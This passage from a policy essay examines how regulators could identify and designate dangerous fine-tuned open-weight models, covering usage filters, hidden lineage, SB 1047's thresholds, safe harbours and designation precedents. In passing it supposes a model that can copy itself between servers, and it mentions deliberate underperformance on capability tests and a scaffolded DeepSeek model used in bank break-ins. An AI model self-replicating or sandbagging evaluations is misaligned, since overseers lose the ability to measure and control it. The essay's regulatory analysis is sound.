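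Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a strong base model on long AI-research tasks and uploads the result with an accurate description but no test scores, and twelve people download it. The model passes the filters for base model and training but is not selected for testing because so few people use it. Selecting models by how widely they are used makes sense if the worry is harm to many customers, but it works poorly for autonomy or AI-research skill, where one user with one copy may be enough to cause harm.

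The regulator could replace this filter cheaply with the short set of ten long tasks from the previous section. Running it would cost $300 to $1,800 per model in computing, or $300,000 to $1.8 million for all 1,000 candidates. The regulator could then test the 100 highest scorers carefully. Staff would still have to investigate suspiciously low scores, but the hobbyist's model would at least be tested.

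The filter for training is harder to repair because it depends on what modifiers disclose. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that only 49.2% of the Hugging Face models it examined had a tag for their general task. The tags are also too broad, since they distinguish a text generator from an image classifier but not an agent from a chatbot. If half of the 20,000 models with capable bases had no useful description, running the short test on those 10,000 would cost $3 million to $18 million. Testing a random sample wouldn't help much. If one model in a thousand were dangerous, a sample of 100 would miss every dangerous one about nine times in ten.

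The study suggests that most untagged models are experiments or inactive, and a regulator could ordinarily ignore them. But someone with something to hide would also leave the description blank. If hosts had to collect declarations, fewer honest developers would leave this information out, and the models still missing it would be more suspicious.

A modifier could also conceal which base model they used. Researchers are developing ways to detect a model's ancestry from the model itself. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares models with their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents, and with unrelated models. Its examples include descendants of Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on much larger models or against someone trying to defeat it.

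A filter of public uploads cannot catch a derivative that its maker never uploads. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Nothing suggests that these models are dangerous, but a company could fine-tune a model for AI research in the same way, keep it on rented servers and never appear among the 100,000.

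### Modifiers and developers out of reach

Regulators may be unable to act against the maker of a dangerous derivative even after finding it. An uploader may use a false name, live outside the EU or be unable to pay a fine. Mätzler reports that the AI Office expects foreign providers to have appointed a representative. But someone hiding from the regulator won't appoint one. Once other people have copied the weights, even a cooperative modifier can't recall them. AISI points out that users can redistribute the copies and run them on unmonitored private systems.

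US lawmakers have had the same difficulty with commercial users. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation's scope included where the models come from and how companies acquire them. The chairs concluded that companies already use these models widely, but that much of that use is hard to track.

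They compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove. Officials could find a Huawei radio on a tower, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that replacing such a model can take months. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, so there were no invoices to trace.

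The chairs also describe break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn. According to public reports, the attacker combined an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model, which means putting an open-weight model in a scaffold. A duty to assess systemic risk would not have stopped the attacker, who was already committing a crime.

The House investigation is about Chinese influence and security, and the chairs do not propose to designate models by test results. A rule based on country of origin would cover a weak Chinese chatbot but miss a dangerous derivative of an American model. The investigation is still good evidence of how far derivatives can spread before a government knows where they are.

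### What designation can still achieve

Most people who use an open-weight model do so through companies other than its maker, and many of those companies are easy to find. This is the best reply to opponents, who can fairly ask what use it is to designate a model whose maker can't be found and whose copies can't be withdrawn.

Hosts are the obvious place to start. If a regulator published the name of a dangerous derivative, Hugging Face could remove it or restrict downloads to approved researchers. This would stop many casual users, though determined ones would get it elsewhere. The host would also have to look for near-copies, because a few more steps of training change the weights enough that a search for the exact file would miss them. Removal would also hurt security researchers and defenders, who use the same models.

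Cloud companies could also restrict who runs large models. The compressed version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested has about 700 billion parameters at one byte each, so its weights take up about 700 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least five of them to hold the weights and more to run the model properly. Most people would have to rent those chips, and a cloud company could refuse to host a designated model for customers who had not taken precautions. The company would need a way to recognise the model without spying on everyone's work, and its refusal would not affect models small enough to run on a laptop.

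Commercial users may respond most readily, because they have lawyers, insurers and customers. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the House chairs' recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", which records the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A government could apply similar rules to designated models from any country. A bank would then have to know whether its software contained one, and a modifier who wanted banks as customers would have a reason to cooperate with testers.

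The AI Act does not yet do this. Designating a model places upper-tier duties on its provider, but no matching duties on hosts, cloud companies or businesses that use the model without significantly changing it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to deal with notices of illegal content, but it is unclear whether a model would count as illegal because its anonymous maker had ignored the AI Act. For designation to work against modifiers they can't reach, lawmakers will have to write duties for these other companies and tie them to the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models.

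## Whether developers could know in advance that they are covered

A bank or a cloud company could look up a designated model on the Commission's public list, but a firm that is still training a model must work out for itself whether the law will apply. *Legal certainty* is the principle that people must be able to tell beforehand what the law requires of them. EU courts treat it as a general principle of law, and American courts can strike down a penal law so vague that people have to guess at its meaning.

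A rule based on test results can leave a developer unsure whether it has any duties at all. A law can provide legal certainty without setting a number. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, which no formula defines, but they know that the duty applies to them. Uncertainty about who is covered matters most under an *automatic capability trigger*, which covers a model as soon as it is capable enough, because a developer that underestimates its model is then already breaking the law. Under case-by-case designation, the duties start only when a regulator decides that the model is covered.

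### The performance clause in California's SB 1047

California nearly adopted an automatic trigger in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom later vetoed, at first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered models trained with enough computing power that they "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a 10^26 model of 2024, as measured by commonly used benchmarks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the aim was to keep powerful models in scope as training became more efficient. The definition then changed several times:

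| Version (2024) | New models in scope | When a fine-tuned model became the modifier's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| March | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | No compute line |
| Early June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | Above 25% of the original training compute |
| Assembly committee, 18 June | Same | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Final text | Same | From 3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million |

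The Senate committee thought the performance clause was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce saw "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice". Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the AI Alliance, a group of technology developers and users, objected to "similar performance (as determined by undefined benchmarks)".

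The clause was also flawed because developers would have had to compare their models with one that nobody had built. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP.

On 20 May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) said he was considering changes to make clear to start-ups and academics that they faced no new requirements. He also defended the bill as clearer than existing negligence law, saying that nobody benefits from rules that are "vague and impossible to know in advance". He removed the performance clause about two weeks later. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics worried most that the clause would cover more models over time, as smaller models came to match the 2024 standard.

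Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) criticizes the change because the new definition would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper, while the old one would have covered more as methods improved. Critics welcomed the change for the same reason. Mowshowitz also argues that the early draft already protected weaker models, since a developer could claim an exemption by pointing out that its model was no more capable than ones known to be safe.

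Critics continued to complain about uncertainty after the clause was removed. In August, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the remaining threshold "arbitrary and shifting", and NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) warned of "broad regulatory uncertainty as to which models are in scope". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* pointed out that a competitor could train a similar model six months later, at lower prices, and fall outside the law.

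These groups opposed the bill for many reasons, so their letters don't show that compute and cost are as hard to predict as performance. But the same amount of training could fall on either side of the bill's $100 million threshold, depending on the chips. Mowshowitz cites rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. The bill dealt with this variation by using the average market price of cloud computing, as reasonably assessed by the developer when training began.

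California has not gone back to a performance clause. Newsom signed a successor bill, SB 53, in 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes the bill's targets as large developers that use an extraordinary amount of computing power.

### Capability is known only after training

A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, but it has to train and test a model to learn what the model can do. This is a serious problem for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft or notifying a regulator.

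Another clause of SB 1047 raised the same problem. To qualify for the exemption, a developer had to judge before training whether its model could be dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", because a developer could not test a model it hadn't trained yet. The Senate committee replied that a developer who couldn't rule out danger could still train the model if it took precautions. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the exemption as confusing, and the committee's amendments removed it.

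A law can avoid the problem by using compute to trigger duties that apply before training and test results to trigger those that apply after. This suits modifiers well. A careful test would add only 6.5% to what the start-up in the earlier example spent on fine-tuning, and the start-up could run it before release. It might still discover expensive duties its investors had not expected, but it would do so before selling anything and could keep the model private or limit what the model did.

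Compute totals can also be uncertain, especially for modifiers. A start-up can't tell whether it has reached a threshold of 25% or a third of the original training compute if it doesn't know the original figure. The June version of SB 1047 therefore required developers who allowed fine-tuning to give modifiers enough information to apply the 25% threshold. The EU instead has a substitute threshold for modifiers who can't find out the original figure. Some counting rules are unclear even to a developer with perfect records. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that neither the AI Act nor the former US executive order settled how to count the compute for a model built from another model that was itself below the threshold.

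A developer can also know its total training compute and still be unsure whether the upper-tier duties apply. If a model passes 10^25 FLOP, its provider may argue that it poses no systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission rejects that argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A provider that waited for the decision before complying would then have complied late.

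A threshold that developers can predict may still be a poor measure of danger. The Assembly committee compared SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold with OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 had reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Small changes in behaviour need not be dangerous, but the committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much compute as its original training used.

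### A line that moves with the most advanced models

The AI Act compares a model with the most advanced models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that regulators review their tests every six months. A developer that begins a nine-month project in January might therefore finish it under a threshold that nobody had published when it set its budget.

If the threshold only rises, the developer has little to fear, because a model below it in January will still be below it in September. The developer might waste money preparing for duties that never apply, but would break no law. New tests are a bigger worry, because if the regulator replaced a knowledge test with a set of long software tasks, a specialised coding agent could move from well below the threshold to well above it without any change to the model.

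Developers can plan more easily for a fixed threshold, but it covers more models each year as the cost of building a model with a given capability falls. SB 1047's performance clause would have worked this way, because it used the standard of 2024. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. Andreessen Horowitz cited figures showing fewer than 10 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2021, and more than 40 in 2023. To keep the number of covered models roughly steady, lawmakers would eventually have to raise the threshold, whether it measures compute or capability.

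Advance notice would solve most of the planning problem. A regulator could publish each new set of tests and its reference model six months before they took effect, and judge every model by the threshold in force when its training began. The fine-tuning run that produced DeepSWE took six days, so a developer modifying a model on that timescale would always know which threshold applied. However, the standards would be older, because with six months' notice and a review every six months, each threshold would be a year old by the time its replacement took effect.

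### Results that depend on the tester

A developer might test its model honestly, get a low score and then learn that a regulator with a better scaffold or a larger token budget got a high one. AISI's experiments with token limits show that the gap between such scores can be large. Under an automatic trigger, the developer would have been breaking the law without knowing it.

A published test protocol would remove much of this uncertainty. It would specify the tasks, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts, so that a developer could run the same test as the regulator. Chance would still affect results near the threshold. If the law covered models that complete at least 40 of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 38% would reach the threshold in more than one run in three. The developer and the regulator could therefore follow the same protocol and disagree about whether the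 model is covered.

A *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people from penalties if they have taken certain steps, would deal with the remaining uncertainty. For example, a start-up that ran the protocol, scored 30% and filed the result would not be liable for failing to carry out upper-tier duties. If the AI Office later got a score of 48% from the same model using better methods, it could designate the model, but the duties would apply only from then on.

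The protection should depend on full disclosure. The start-up would also have to report its results in any private scaffold, or it could use a weak public test to hide a strong agent. It would lose the protection if it deliberately made the model do badly. With those conditions, a safe harbour would partly address the worry that a capability trigger discourages testing, because a firm that tested would be better protected than one that didn't.

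The March version of SB 1047 made a similar allowance for a developer that wrongly but reasonably certified its model as safe. The developer would still have complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. That works for a company that controls its model, but a developer that has published the weights can shut down only its own copy.

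### A scaffold that somebody else builds later

After an open-weight model is released, a third party can publish a scaffold that raises it above the capability threshold. An automatic trigger would then cover the developer, even if the developer had tested the model with every good scaffold it could find and had not changed it since.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes a related gap. AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, go through an assessment before they reach the market. Officials can judge a later change by checking whether it was anticipated in that assessment. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare against. CERRE also asks who should be responsible when an agent with new tools takes on high-risk work that no company assigned to it, and finds the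 Act's current wording poorly suited to this question.

As a starting point, the developer would record at release which scaffolds it had tried and how the model scored in each. A safe harbour would protect the developer against scaffolds invented later. If one of these made the model dangerous, the regulator would have to designate the model before any duty applied.

Designation notifies the developer that it is covered, but the developer still can't control weights it has already published. It could not meet a duty to prevent misuse of every copy, however clearly the regulator announced that duty. It could still warn users, report incidents it learned of, and test its next model in the new scaffold. Scott Wiener's California bill, SB 1047, made the same distinction by applying its shutdown requirement only to copies in the developer's possession. A regulator that designates an old open-weight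 model should limit the developer's duties in the same way, but the AI Act does not clearly provide for that.

### How much freedom officials would have

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria but not how much each one counts, so a developer who has read them all may still not know how the Commission will decide. Companies may fear that officials will cover whichever models are in the news. This objection applies more to case-by-case designation than to an automatic trigger, which treats models with the same score alike.

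Opponents of SB 1047 made the same complaint about a much narrower power. The bill would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027, which Andreessen Horowitz called "unchecked discretion". The Assembly committee thought the discretion "considerably constrained". The agency would have had to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and it could not have changed the $100 million floor. A power to pick out one company's model calls for stronger protections than this power to set a general rule.

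The AI Act has some of these. Providers of general-purpose models have procedural rights borrowed from EU product law, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. A designated provider can also challenge the decision in court and, after six months, ask for reassessment. But the Act has no grace period between designation and the start of the upper-tier duties. The Commission did give the industry time when the rules were new. According to its FAQ, full enforcement began a year after the duties took effect, and providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

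A designated start-up would need time too, since it may never have done a systemic-risk assessment. The Commission could require incident reports at once and allow three months for the full assessment. A long grace period is harder to justify if the model can already copy itself between servers.

### Designation under the Digital Markets Act

The EU has more experience of designation in competition policy. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on *gatekeepers*, large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it passes certain financial thresholds and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *A Game of Hide and Seek* explains that the DMA guards against covering too many or too few services by letting companies rebut the presumption and letting the Commission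 designate services that do not meet the thresholds.

The Commission has used both powers. It designated Apple's tablet system iPadOS, which missed the numerical thresholds, but not its messaging service iMessage, which met them, according to RPC's *EU designates Apple a gatekeeper for iPadOS but not for iMessage* (2024). A company with a strong case can avoid designation quickly. Apple notified the Commission about Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025, and ten weeks later the Commission announced that it had accepted Apple's arguments against designating them, in *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026).

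Designation takes longer when a service falls below the DMA's quantitative thresholds. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services on 18 November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026. The companies now have six months to comply. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, published before the final decision, describes these as the first cases to rest entirely on the DMA's qualitative criteria and argues that the Commission mistakes large companies for gatekeepers.

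The DMA shows that a numerical presumption and individual decisions can work together, and that companies can operate under criteria such as "important gateway" if they get a hearing and time to adapt. But gatekeepers are rich, easy to find and slow to change. Amazon's cloud service was much the same business after the 385-day investigation as before it. At the rate METR measured, the time horizons of the best AI models grow nearly eightfold over the same period. People would have stopped using most derivatives before an investigation of that length ended.

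### The MetLife judgment

The United States has used a similar power over financial companies. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators, place a company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. The council used published thresholds, including $50 billion in assets, only to decide which companies to examine closely. In December 2014 it designated the insurer MetLife, which sued.

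On 30 March 2016 a federal judge in Washington cancelled the designation. The problem was how the council had applied the law, not the law's broad wording. In its 2012 guidance, the council had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it assumed distress and considered the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. The judge also found that the council had not properly estimated the losses other firms might suffer, and had wrongly refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

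The judgment suggests that open criteria can be fair if courts hold officials to the method they have published. EU courts also expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them. This makes a published test protocol more valuable to developers but riskier for the regulator. If the protocol allowed 10 million tokens per task and the AI Office designated a model based on a run with 50 million, the company could argue, as MetLife did, that the regulator had departed from its published method. The protocol should therefore specify in advance when testers may exceed the limit, for example when the score is still rising as the budget runs out.

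The comparison has limits. MetLife could afford a 15-month legal fight, and the council had audited accounts to work from, though it used them badly. A designated financial company can also shrink until it is no longer a threat, as General Electric's lending business did before it was released from supervision in 2016. A start-up could withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but no developer can withdraw one that thousands of people have downloaded.

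### Which objections defeat which rule

| Objection | Automatic capability trigger | Case-by-case designation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability is unknown before training | Defeats duties during training, but not duties after a test | Not defeated, because duties start with the decision |
| The line moves | Manageable with six months' notice | Manageable, though companies still can't predict the decision |
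| Results depend on the tester | Defeats the rule unless it has a fixed protocol and a safe harbour | Not defeated, but the regulator must defend its test |
| Someone builds a better scaffold later | Defeats the rule for models already released | Defeats only duties that need control of published copies |
| Officials have wide discretion | A minor problem if the tests and line are fixed | The main weakness, and fatal without published methods, a hearing and court review |

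An automatic trigger for the full upper-tier duties fails because it is unfair to developers. A developer could become liable because of a stranger's scaffold or a tester's larger budget, however careful it was. A fixed protocol with a safe harbour would remove the unfairness, but the rule would then cover only models that do well on one standard test on one occasion.

A law could still impose a smaller automatic duty. It could require any company that sells a modified agent to run a short published test and report any score above the line, with no further duties unless the regulator designates the model. The company would know exactly what to do, and a mistake would have minor consequences. The start-up could afford to run the short set of ten long tasks. Hobbyists who upload models for free could give the brief declaration instead, so they wouldn't have to pay for a test to share a small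 project.
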